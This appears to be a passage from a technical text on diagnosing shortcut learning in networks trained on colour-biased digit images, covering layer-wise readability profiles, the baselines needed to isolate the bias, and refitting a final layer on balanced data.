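A profile also can't show which block is responsible for the shortcut. The digit is less readable at layer 5 than at layer 3, but that fall could come from the biased images, the architecture, or training in general. To isolate the effect of the bias, the researcher needs the profile of a network trained on balanced digits as well as the untrained baseline. Even then, the difference between the biased and balanced networks' profiles shows only where readability changes. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments, the blocks interacted so strongly that their separate effects on the error did not add up to the total effect.

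Anyone who has the balanced, labelled images for a digit profile can also fit a new last layer with almost no extra work. It makes sense to try that first and to compare accuracy on the rare combinations of colour and digit, because average accuracy on biased images may fall when the repair succeeds.
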